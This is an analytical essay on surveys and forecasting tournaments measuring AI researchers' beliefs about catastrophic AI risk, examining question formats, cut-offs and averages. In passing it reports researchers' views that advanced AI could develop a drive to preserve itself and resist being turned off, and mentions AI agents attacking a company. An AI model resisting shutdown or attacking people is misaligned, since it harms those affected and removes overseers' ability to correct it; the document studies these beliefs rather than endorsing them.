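Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. Respondents read 32 statements about their field and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree" for each. The team left out a neutral option to make people consider where they stood, and told them to choose a weak answer even if they leaned only slightly to one side. Anyone who couldn't choose could say that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to answer.

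One statement was that decisions made by AI or machine-learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed, either firmly or weakly. On every statement, fewer than 20% of respondents didn't take a side, so between 29% and 36% of the whole sample agreed with this one.

The target population was the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the main computational linguistics venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this condition, about 5% of the population. Michael and colleagues mostly advertised the survey instead of inviting people from a list, so this 5% isn't a response rate in the usual sense. They used a mailing list, conference flyers, Slack and Twitter, and also sent personal invitations to 568 senior authors. Twitter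 was the most common way respondents had heard of the survey (37%). Americans were overrepresented, making up 58% of respondents compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't take part, the share of the population that agrees could be anywhere from about 2% to 97%.

Michael and colleagues suggest that 36% understates how many respondents are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts, because some said that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and that they would have agreed with something milder. That is probably true for milder harms, but the figure may overstate concern about catastrophes on this scale, since a researcher can find an event plausible and still think it very unlikely. Other respondents objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the data, the design and the uses.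 They could disagree with the statement and still expect people to cause a catastrophe with AI.

Counting weak and firm agreement together can also make a group look more committed than it is. On another statement in the same survey, 30% agreed at least weakly that funding and jobs in the field would fall by at least half within ten years, but only 7% chose plain "agree".

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

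After each group of statements, respondents guessed what share of the target population would agree with each statement. They chose among five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and the team averaged the midpoints.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
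| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 49% | 51% |
| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands language | 47% | 36% |

The 30-point error on scaling was the largest in the survey. Respondents' predictions were more accurate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expected a fairly even split, and 58% agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. Michael and colleagues do not list the error on the catastrophe statement among their main mismatches.

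These errors are a good reason to survey researchers. People in a field talk to each other constantly and can still be off by 30 points when they estimate how many of their colleagues hold a common opinion, so an assessor who relies on a few conversations with experts may do no better.

But the "actual" shares describe the 327 respondents, whereas the guesses were about all 6,323 people, so some guesses may have been closer to the truth than the survey. For example, 82% of academics but only 58% of people in industry thought private firms had too much influence on the field. Academics made up 73% of the sample, and if that was more than their share of the population, the survey would overstate agreement. Biased participation probably doesn't explain the whole error on scaling, because if 47% of the population believed in scaling, believers must have been less than a quarter as likely to take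 part as everyone else.

### One worry per person

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues object to probability questions in principle. They argue that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and diverse their opinions are. Their own survey combined agreement scales with the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Its first results appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

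The team drew its sample from people who had written papers in four AI-related categories on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post work before peer review. This group is larger than the one AI Impacts draws from its six venues, and it includes social scientists who study AI. In June 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people, without offering payment, and it analysed 4,260 responses. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, but the responses it analysed came from 4.3% of those invited.

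Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Ananya Karanam, who did most of the work of sorting the answers into categories, calls the result a corrective to media hype in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

The 3.4% put extinction ahead of every other worry, but a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. The result is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, in which about half of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance.

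AI Impacts asked respondents to rate separately how much concern various scenarios deserve, so they could express concern about both extinction and fake news. In December 2024, 83% saw cause for substantial or extreme concern about false information, and 46% did about powerful AI with badly set goals. In the UCL survey, fielded six months earlier, respondents could give only one answer, and 8.8% named misinformation while 4.0% named alignment and control, the nearest category to badly set goals. Both concerns were roughly ten times as common in the AI Impacts survey. The populations and wordings differ, but the one-answer limit probably explains most of the contrast between 3% and the higher figures.

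The size of the group also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted "existential risk", "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" as separate categories. Together they include between 4.0% and 8.4% of respondents, depending on how many people fell into more than one category. Karanam acknowledges that more people worried about control or alignment than about existential risk itself. But not all of them had extinction in mind. One answer the team placed under alignment and control was about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests.

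O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. That is a lot to infer from a question about worries, especially since 51% of the same respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI or specify a date. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%).

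The team also reports that 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks. This includes the 33% who called the two equal, according to Tech Brew (2025). A single question about the balance can't distinguish people who see little at stake from people who expect both great benefits and great dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Bao and colleagues, that tried to separate these views by grouping 2,352 AI scientists according to their patterns of answers. The largest group, at 41%, saw high risks and high benefits, so it fits neither side of a division into optimists and pessimists. Another 21% were mainly positive, and under 10% were sceptical.

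### The AAAI panel survey

AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research that a panel prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were from academia and 19% from corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, so the results for each theme come from people who were interested enough to choose it. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports that 36% of respondents, or about 171 people, answered the questions on its theme.

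O'Donovan and colleagues cite two results from the AAAI survey. 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.

Some of the 76% who doubt that scaling will be enough may still worry about catastrophic risk, because they expect a different method to produce dangerous AI or because they fear systems well short of AGI. The 77% who favor an "acceptable" balance of risks and benefits aren't necessarily worried, since that goal appeals both to people who fear extinction and to people who think AGI is a distraction from useful work.

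### The poll behind the November 2026 headline

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced models. The source is probably an online poll by Cybernews, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes in more detail. Between 1 and 9 October, Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Of these, 39.2% wanted frontier development to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, a total of 54.9%. Another 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

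The percentages fit a total of 102 answers to this question, so the majority is 56 people. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about ten points, and the true share could be as low as 45%. But nothing suggests the sample was random. Playtech gives no response rate and does not explain how Cybernews found its respondents. It also paraphrases the questions in Romanian instead of giving their exact wording.

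The poll is more useful as an example of how many different camps one small sample can contain.

| Opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| It is very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI will pose a major risk to humanity within five years | 63.7% |
| Frontier development should slow down or pause | 54.9% |
| AI's long-term effect on humanity will be very or fairly good | 48.5% |
| AI's long-term effect on humanity will be somewhat or extremely negative | 29.1% |
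| AI that pursues unintended goals is the greatest risk of the next ten years | 20.4% |

A journalist could truthfully report that 64%, 55%, 29% or 20% of these researchers are worried, depending on which result the journalist cites. At least a dozen of the researchers must have said a major risk from self-improving AI was plausible while also expecting AI's long-term effect to be good.

### Why agreement and probability do not convert

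It would be convenient if a result like "36% find it plausible" could stand in for a result like "36% give it at least a 10% chance". To see why it can't, let $p_i$ be the probability that respondent $i$ gives a catastrophe, and let $t_i$ be the lowest probability that this person would call "plausible". If people answer consistently, the share who agree that the catastrophe is plausible is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,p_i \ge t_i\,]$$

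where the term in the sum is 1 if $p_i$ is at least $t_i$ and 0 if it isn't. In a probability survey, respondents give their $p_i$, and readers can compare every answer with the same cut-off. In an agreement survey, readers see only $A$, and both $p_i$ and $t_i$ remain unknown.

Suppose three researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%, 8% and 30%. If "plausible" means at least 1%, all three agree that a catastrophe is plausible. If it means at least 10%, only one does. The share who agree falls from 100% to 33%, although their estimates haven't changed.

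People may also use "plausible" differently, so someone who agrees may see a lower risk than someone who disagrees. If the researcher at 2% calls anything above 1% plausible, and the one at 8% reserves the word for 10% or more, the first will agree and the second will disagree.

If we convert agreement into a probability anyway, real surveys give an odd result. In 2023, 41% of the AI Impacts respondents who saw the 100-year version gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. A disaster as bad as a nuclear war needn't be as severe as extinction, so it should be at least about as likely. If the language researchers surveyed in 2022 had held similar views, around 41% or more of them would have given such a disaster at least a 10% chance. Only 36% called it plausible, which would mean that some researchers think a chance of 10% or more is too small to count as plausible. That is hard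 to believe. More likely, the two groups held different views, the release of ChatGPT between the surveys changed people's minds, or the phrase about AI "decisions" put some people off. Asking for a percentage may also draw out higher numbers than people would otherwise have in mind. We can't tell from these two results which explanation is right.

Comparisons between groups can mislead in the same way. In the NLP survey, 46% of women and 53% of members of underrepresented minorities agreed with the catastrophe statement, compared with 36% of all respondents. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups are more pessimistic because they already suffer harm from technology. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, however, women tended to expect less extreme outcomes than men. The women in the two samples may have held different views, or women may have needed less evidence than men to call a disaster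 plausible.

### Seeing a risk and wanting a policy

AI Impacts' December 2024 answers about the pace of AI development suggested that researchers who see a danger don't necessarily want a slowdown. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may oppose a slowdown because they expect AI to cure diseases, or because they think less careful developers would take the lead. Another researcher may support a slowdown to protect jobs, even if they put the chance of catastrophe at only 0.1%.

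Researchers' support for safety research is only loosely connected to the probability they give the worst outcomes. In 2019, 68% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* said that AI safety should receive higher priority. In AI Impacts' December 2024 wave, 72% favoured more safety research. Over the same period, the median probability of the worst outcomes went from 2% to 10%. The two medians are hard to compare because the questions were worded differently, but someone inferring the probabilities from support for safety research would have concluded that they had hardly changed.

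Supporting more safety research is also easy for respondents, because more money for it doesn't obviously require anyone to stop their own work, whereas a slower pace might. In December 2024, 34% preferred a slower pace, less than half the share that wanted more safety research.

In the UCL survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than the others to worry about existential risk or alignment, but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The people who worried and the people who wanted speed may be different people, since only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named such a risk as their main worry. But an assessor who treated support for speed as a sign of low concern would wrongly conclude that this group was less worried about these risks than the others.

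Even two questions about pace may measure different opinions. According to Tech Brew, about 40% of the UCL respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Those who disagreed include people content with the current pace, so the 40% doesn't measure support for slowing down. The 34% from December 2024 and the 55% from October 2026 are more comparable. The increase would make sense after a summer in which AI agents attacked a company and the head of Anthropic called for slower development. But AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic, while Cybernews asked which pace they wanted, and nobody knows how similar the two samples were.

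### Choosing a format for an assessment

An assessment that states how many researchers see at least a 10% risk has to cite a probability survey, because agreement surveys don't contain that number. If the survey team publishes the individual answers, readers who prefer a cut-off of 1% or 30% can recount them. Some of the Nordic experts refused to give a number, but at least 95% of the people who saw AI Impacts' extinction-level questions in 2023 answered them. However, the probabilities people give may depend on the answer format, and some may express a vague attitude more than a careful estimate.

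Agreement scales are the better choice for policies, where an opinion has no natural probability. They can also reveal change over time. If a team puts the same statement to the same kind of sample every two years, a rise in agreement from 36% to 50% indicates a shift in opinion even if nobody knows exactly what respondents mean by "plausible", as long as they keep meaning the same thing. The team would have to guard against acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they are given, for example by giving half of the sample the opposite statement.

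A team could combine the two formats by asking respondents whether they agree that "there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100." Respondents would only have to decide whether the chance is at least 10%, and readers would know what agreement meant in numbers. Mentioning 10% might make that figure seem reasonable. To check, the team could randomly assign respondents to see 1%, 10% or 30% in the statement, or to type their own percentage. If the share who agreed with the 10% statement matched the share who typed 10% or more, an assessment could cite either figure with more confidence. If the shares differed widely, it would have to report both.

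## How far individual estimates spread, and where to draw the line

AI researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk range from zero to near certainty, so the number who count as worried depends on whether a survey statement mentions 1%, 10% or 30%. The full spread of answers is also evidence about whether researchers form separate camps or differ by degrees.

### A block of zeros and a long tail

The most detailed published breakdown comes from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which 559 people divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. AI Impacts reports that 25% of respondents gave that outcome exactly 0% and 48% gave it at least 10%. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), 9% gave it at least 50%. About 27% of respondents therefore gave it more than zero but less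 than 10%, and about 39% gave it at least 10% but less than 50%.

The zeros are hard to interpret because some respondents may think disaster is impossible, while others may think it too unlikely to bother with. The format encourages rounding, since someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance has to type 0.0001 and make the other four answers add up to 99.9999. Grace and colleagues don't give the share of zeros for 2023, but they report that 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome, so at most 36% can have given the worst outcome a zero.

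Answers also cluster at round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%, so a fifth answered from 5% to just under 10%. Few people type 6% or 7%, so most of that fifth probably answered exactly 5%. With so many identical answers, the median can stay the same even if opinion shifts quite a lot.

A minority of high answers pulls the mean well above the median. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives both figures for each version of the extinction question.

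| 2023 question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar, general version | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss-of-control version | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year version | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad", one of five outcomes | 5% | 9% |

These figures imply that, on the general version, the 47% of respondents who gave 10% or more gave at least 28% on average. At least half of all respondents gave 5% or less, so together they added at most 2.5 points to the mean. Another 3% or so gave less than 10% and added at most 0.3 points. At least 13.4 points must therefore have come from the 47%.

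On the five-outcome question, the 38% of respondents who gave 10% or more can't have averaged more than about 24%, even if everyone else answered zero. When respondents had to divide 100% among the outcomes, fewer of them gave 10% or more, and those who did gave lower numbers.

The tail can grow without affecting the median. In 2016, 3% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance. That share had tripled by 2022, but the median was 5% in both years. Optimistic estimates have a long tail too. In 2023, the median for "extremely good" was 10% and the mean was 23%, so a minority of researchers were very confident of an extremely good outcome.

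### The same people at different cut-offs

The table below shows how fewer researchers count as worried as the cut-off rises. The first two columns come from the "extremely bad" question. The third combines the three versions of the extinction question from December 2024, using the figures Portfolio and Hanania reported.

| Cut-off | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0% | 75% | at least 64% | at least 75% |
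| At least 5% | more than half | 58% | at least 51% |
| At least 10% | 48% | 38% | 51% |
| At least 25% | not reported | not reported | 26% |
| At least 50% | 9% | not reported | not reported |

A writer could use the same answers to one question in the 2022 survey to report truthfully that 75% of respondents saw some risk of an extremely bad outcome, or that 91% thought such an outcome less likely than not.

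Because so many people choose round numbers, the size of a camp also depends on whether it includes those exactly on the line. Grace and colleagues describe their 10% camp as both "at least" and "greater than" 10%, though only "at least" fits their medians. The second wording has spread to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which cites AI Impacts for the claim that roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance. In the 2024 data, 51% gave at least 10%, but the share who gave more than 10% could be from 26% to 50%. At the 5% line in 2023, excluding answers of exactly 5% could reduce the camp from 58% to as little as 38%.

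Answer ranges cause a similar problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used "Under 5%" as its lowest option and counted it as 2.5%, so an estimate of one in a million would have counted the same as an estimate of 4%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 42% of researchers gave answers to the "extremely bad" question that would have fallen into that option. The Harvard options also shared endpoints, so a person at exactly 20% could pick either "5–20%" or "20–40%".

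One way to choose a cut-off is to start from a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $L$. It is worth taking, on average, if the probability of the disaster is greater than

$$p^* = \frac{C}{L}$$

If a precaution's downsides are a hundredth as large as the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above 1%. But this cut-off varies with the precaution, and people who disagree about how bad extinction would be will set different cut-offs for the same precaution. An assessment that isn't tied to a particular decision would do better to report the share of respondents above each of several cut-offs. AI Impacts publishes its respondents' anonymised answers, so these shares would be easy to calculate.

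One place to draw the line is at 50%, because saying that researchers "expect" a catastrophe implies that they think it more likely than not. At most 9% of the 2022 respondents thought that.

### What the averages hide

Reporting an average avoids having to choose a cut-off, but the result can depend on whether it is the mean or the median. If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%.

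Forecasters sometimes use a third average, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 10% is odds of 1/9. For $n$ people, we multiply the odds together, take the $n$th root and convert the result back to a probability:

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{G}{1+G}$$

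For the five researchers, $G$ is about 0.0226, which gives a probability of 2.2%. Changing one answer at a time shows how each average responds.

| | Original answers | 50% changed to 90% | 0.01% changed to one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.2% | 3.4% | 0.23% |

Ten of the mean's 13.2 points come from the highest answer, and the mean barely reflects disagreement among people who all think the risk is tiny. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to that disagreement, and one sceptic who becomes more extreme can cut it by a factor of ten. The median stays the same when the highest or lowest answers become more extreme, so it doesn't show how alarmed the most worried researchers are or how dismissive the least worried are.

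A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever everyone else says. A quarter of the 2022 respondents gave that answer, so an analyst would have to replace the zeros with some small number. Replacing them with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% would lower the combined odds by a factor of about 5.6. The result would depend partly on the analyst's guess about what respondents meant by "0%".

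The mean has a direct connection to the size of camps. Let $S(c)$ be the share of respondents who give a probability of at least $c$. Then

$$\bar{p} = \int_0^1 S(c)\,dc$$

The mean is therefore the average size of the camp across every possible cut-off from 0 to 100%. In 2023, the mean on the general version of the question was 16.2%, while the camp was 47% of respondents at the 10% cut-off and much smaller at high cut-offs. Many different distributions have the same mean, so readers can't work out the size of any particular camp from the mean alone.

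### Spread within one kind of expert

Percentages near zero can hide enormous disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament let participants give much smaller probabilities of human extinction from AI. Among its 88 superforecasters, who had measured records of accurate short-run forecasts, the highest probability for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave answers spread fairly evenly between about one in a thousand and near certainty.

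The superforecasters disagreed more than the AI experts in orders of magnitude, but less in percentage points. Half the superforecasters gave 0.38% or less, so most of their estimates were close together, while the AI experts' estimates covered almost the whole scale. Both measures are valid. The difference between one in a million and one in a thousand matters to someone comparing AI with asteroids, even though it changes the estimated chance of survival by only a tenth of a percentage point. Estimates of 10% and 60% are 50 percentage points apart, though they differ by only a factor of six.

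The spread also depends on the deadline. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, but their answers covered about ten orders of magnitude. In relative terms, they disagreed much more about the risk in the next few years than about the risk by 2100, on which they looked fairly close together.

The median estimates of AI experts and forecasters for 2100 differed by a factor of about eight, but estimates within each group differed by far more. Whether someone is an AI expert is therefore a poor guide to their estimate. An assessment that gives only group medians could wrongly suggest that AI experts agree with each other and that the main disagreement is between them and forecasters.

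### Worried optimists

About a third of the 2023 respondents were net optimists who still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so researchers did not form two separate camps. Overall, 68% of respondents were net optimists and 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That means about 35% were net optimists who gave it less than 5%, about 25% gave it at least 5% and were not net optimists, and about 7% were in neither group.

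| Share of all 2023 respondents | At least 5% for "extremely bad" | Less than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes more likely than bad | 33% | 35% |
| Good outcomes not more likely than bad | 25% | 7% |

More than half of the people who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were optimists on balance. With a cut-off of 10%, between 6% and 33% of the sample were in both groups. The minimum is 6% because 38% gave at least a 10% chance and only 32% were not optimists. At 50% there is no overlap, because nobody who gives an extremely bad outcome half of their probability can think good outcomes more likely than bad. The 9% who gave at least a 50% chance in 2022 are therefore the only group in these data that is clearly separate from the optimists, but they are far too few to represent everyone who sees a serious risk.

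The answers also look more like a continuous range than like two camps, which should leave a gap in the middle of the distribution. In 2022, 66% of respondents answered above zero and below 50%, and in 2024 the middle half of the answers to the extinction question ran from 1% to 25%. These figures don't rule out a group of firm disbelievers among those who answered zero, since nobody knows how many of them meant "impossible".

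Other answers suggest that few researchers firmly dismiss the risk. The 2023 survey summarised an argument by Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI system would pursue exactly the goal people gave it, even if they had left out something they cared about. Only 5% of the 1,322 respondents called this "not a real problem", and another 9% thought it was real but unimportant. More than half (54%) called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

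People can also share a worry and still think most of those who voice it are confused. Of 671 respondents in 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. These 671 were a random part of the sample, so presumably about 58% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If so, at least 13% held both views.

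### Disagreement and doubt

A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is mostly expressing uncertainty about the future, and may not disagree with anyone. A mean of 10% can reflect only shared uncertainty, if everyone gives that answer, or only disagreement, if a tenth are sure of catastrophe and the rest rule it out.

For any set of answers with mean $\bar{p}$, we can separate the two:

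$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The left side measures the total uncertainty of someone who trusts each respondent equally. The first term on the right is the respondents' average uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between them.

The February 2026 summit on existential security published enough data to separate disagreement among its guests from each guest's own uncertainty. The 59 guests gave a mean probability of 34.1% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100, with a standard deviation of 24.2 points. The total variance is 0.341 × 0.659, or about 0.225, and the variance from disagreement is 0.242 squared, or about 0.059. Although the answers ranged from 5% to 95%, disagreement accounts for only about a quarter of the total, and the guests' own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

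People may also be unsure of the number they give. Before the Harvard talk, only 17% of the audience said they were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate. About an hour later, 35 of the 89 people had moved to a different answer range, 29 of them upwards. Because people can change camps this quickly, their camp is a weak basis for calling them opponents or supporters.

### The tool view and the agent view

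Cut-offs group people by their estimates but don't show the reasons behind them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field instead looked for beliefs that tend to go together. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in an AI safety fellowship, who made up most of the safety researchers.

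Respondents used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with nine statements, which Field drew from common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. Field concluded that experts cluster into two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to agree that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

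These clusters help describe what the argument is about, but they group statements, not people. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Such links would appear if researchers formed two groups, but also if their views were spread along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed.

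The two views overlap. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which belongs to the agent view, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, which belongs to the tool view. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements. These answers are consistent, since a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still worth some concern.

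Field's recruitment method may also have strengthened the pattern. The published averages for safety researchers are all consistent with a group of only seven people. They averaged 1.57 out of 5 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics, and they were just as far from everyone else on whether people can always turn AI off. These two gaps alone would produce a correlation of a little over 0.1 between the statements, even if the other respondents' answers to them were unrelated.

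### Whether sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the arguments

Field also asked how well respondents knew various technical terms. In the detailed results, 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, though the abstract describes this figure as the share who had heard of it. Another 63% had either never heard of the term or only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

Even so, many respondents knew little about the field's main ideas. For example, 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. The figure was 43% for "empirical risk minimization", a standard idea in machine-learning theory.

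People who knew the safety terms were generally more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance, though only about 25 people knew the term. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without its own goals, compared with 41% of the others. Chance could easily explain this smaller difference in such a small sample.

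Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read that literature, and safety researchers know its terms because they use them at work. Field's experiment offers little support for the suggestion. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents' opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. Field takes this as a sign that the worldviews are robust. It could also mean that five minutes of reading isn't enough to change anyone's mind, or that the study was too small to detect a change, since only 87 people got past the reading.

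In AI Impacts' 2023 data, the median answer on the extinction questions was 9% among those who had thought a lot about superhuman machines and 5% among those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave more than 10%, a much larger difference that would be stronger support. But these shares are less believable, because they conflict with the medians and don't fit the survey's total. They imply that about 1,000 of the 1,734 people in the two groups gave more than 10%. Only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more, which would leave fewer than 30 among the other 970.

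For an official assessment, Field's clusters are better evidence than a cut-off of why researchers disagree. But they don't show how many researchers hold each of the two worldviews, because Field doesn't assign respondents to them. A cut-off is partly arbitrary, but it at least produces a count that other people can check.

Bao and colleagues sorted the respondents themselves into groups, which comes closer to counting camps. The largest group, which saw both high risks and high benefits, resembles the worried optimists of 2023. But such statistical methods can divide even a smooth range of opinion into groups. To show that the groups are real, researchers would have to check that several groups fit the answers better than a single scale, and that most people land in the same group when they take the survey again.

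## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Most of the opinions counted so far took minutes to give, and Dietterich doubts that most of AI Impacts' respondents analysed the risk carefully before answering. Forecasting tournaments partly address his concern, because their organisers pay people to spend months on their estimates, defend them in writing and argue with others who disagree. Few people accept such an offer, so a tournament collects only dozens of these considered opinions, while a survey can collect thousands of quick ones.

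### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions over a year or two. (The account of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the two totals.)

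Karger and colleagues, whose 2023 report describes the tournament, looked for experts by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Independent analysts reviewed the backgrounds of the hundreds of people who expressed interest, and the most qualified got places. The 80 experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 who studied long-run risks in general.

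The tournament had four stages. Participants first made individual forecasts, then revised them in teams, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. Superforecasters and experts debated each other only after months of work, and some participants recalled that they had lost energy by then. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), says the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions.

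The institute used financial rewards to encourage careful forecasting. It could reward accuracy on questions that would soon have an answer, and it gave prizes for written rationales that helped others forecast better. But it could not reward a correct forecast of extinction by 2100. For questions beyond 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, with the closest predictions scoring highest. As Hadshar describes the rule, a participant's own probability of extinction did not affect the score, so the scoring gave participants no financial reason to report that probability honestly.

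### An eightfold gap

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years. It defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. The medians for events caused by AI were as follows.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
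| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The 95% confidence interval for the median forecast of extinction by 2100 is 0.49% to 10% among AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% among superforecasters. These intervals show how uncertain each median is, not how widely individual forecasts vary. The gap between the medians is probably not due to chance alone, but the intervals are wide and overlap, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than eight.

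The medians also point to camps of opinion, though only small ones. At least 15 of the 30 AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% or more, and at least half of the superforecasters put it at 2.13% or less.

Superforecasters took AI risk seriously even though they put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.38%. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, about twice their figure for AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The institute also asked everyone, before and after the tournament, how they would divide $10,000, the time of 100 researchers and a budget of $50 billion among the risks. According to Hadshar, both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk.

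Few participants in the persuasion tournament, even among the most active, changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

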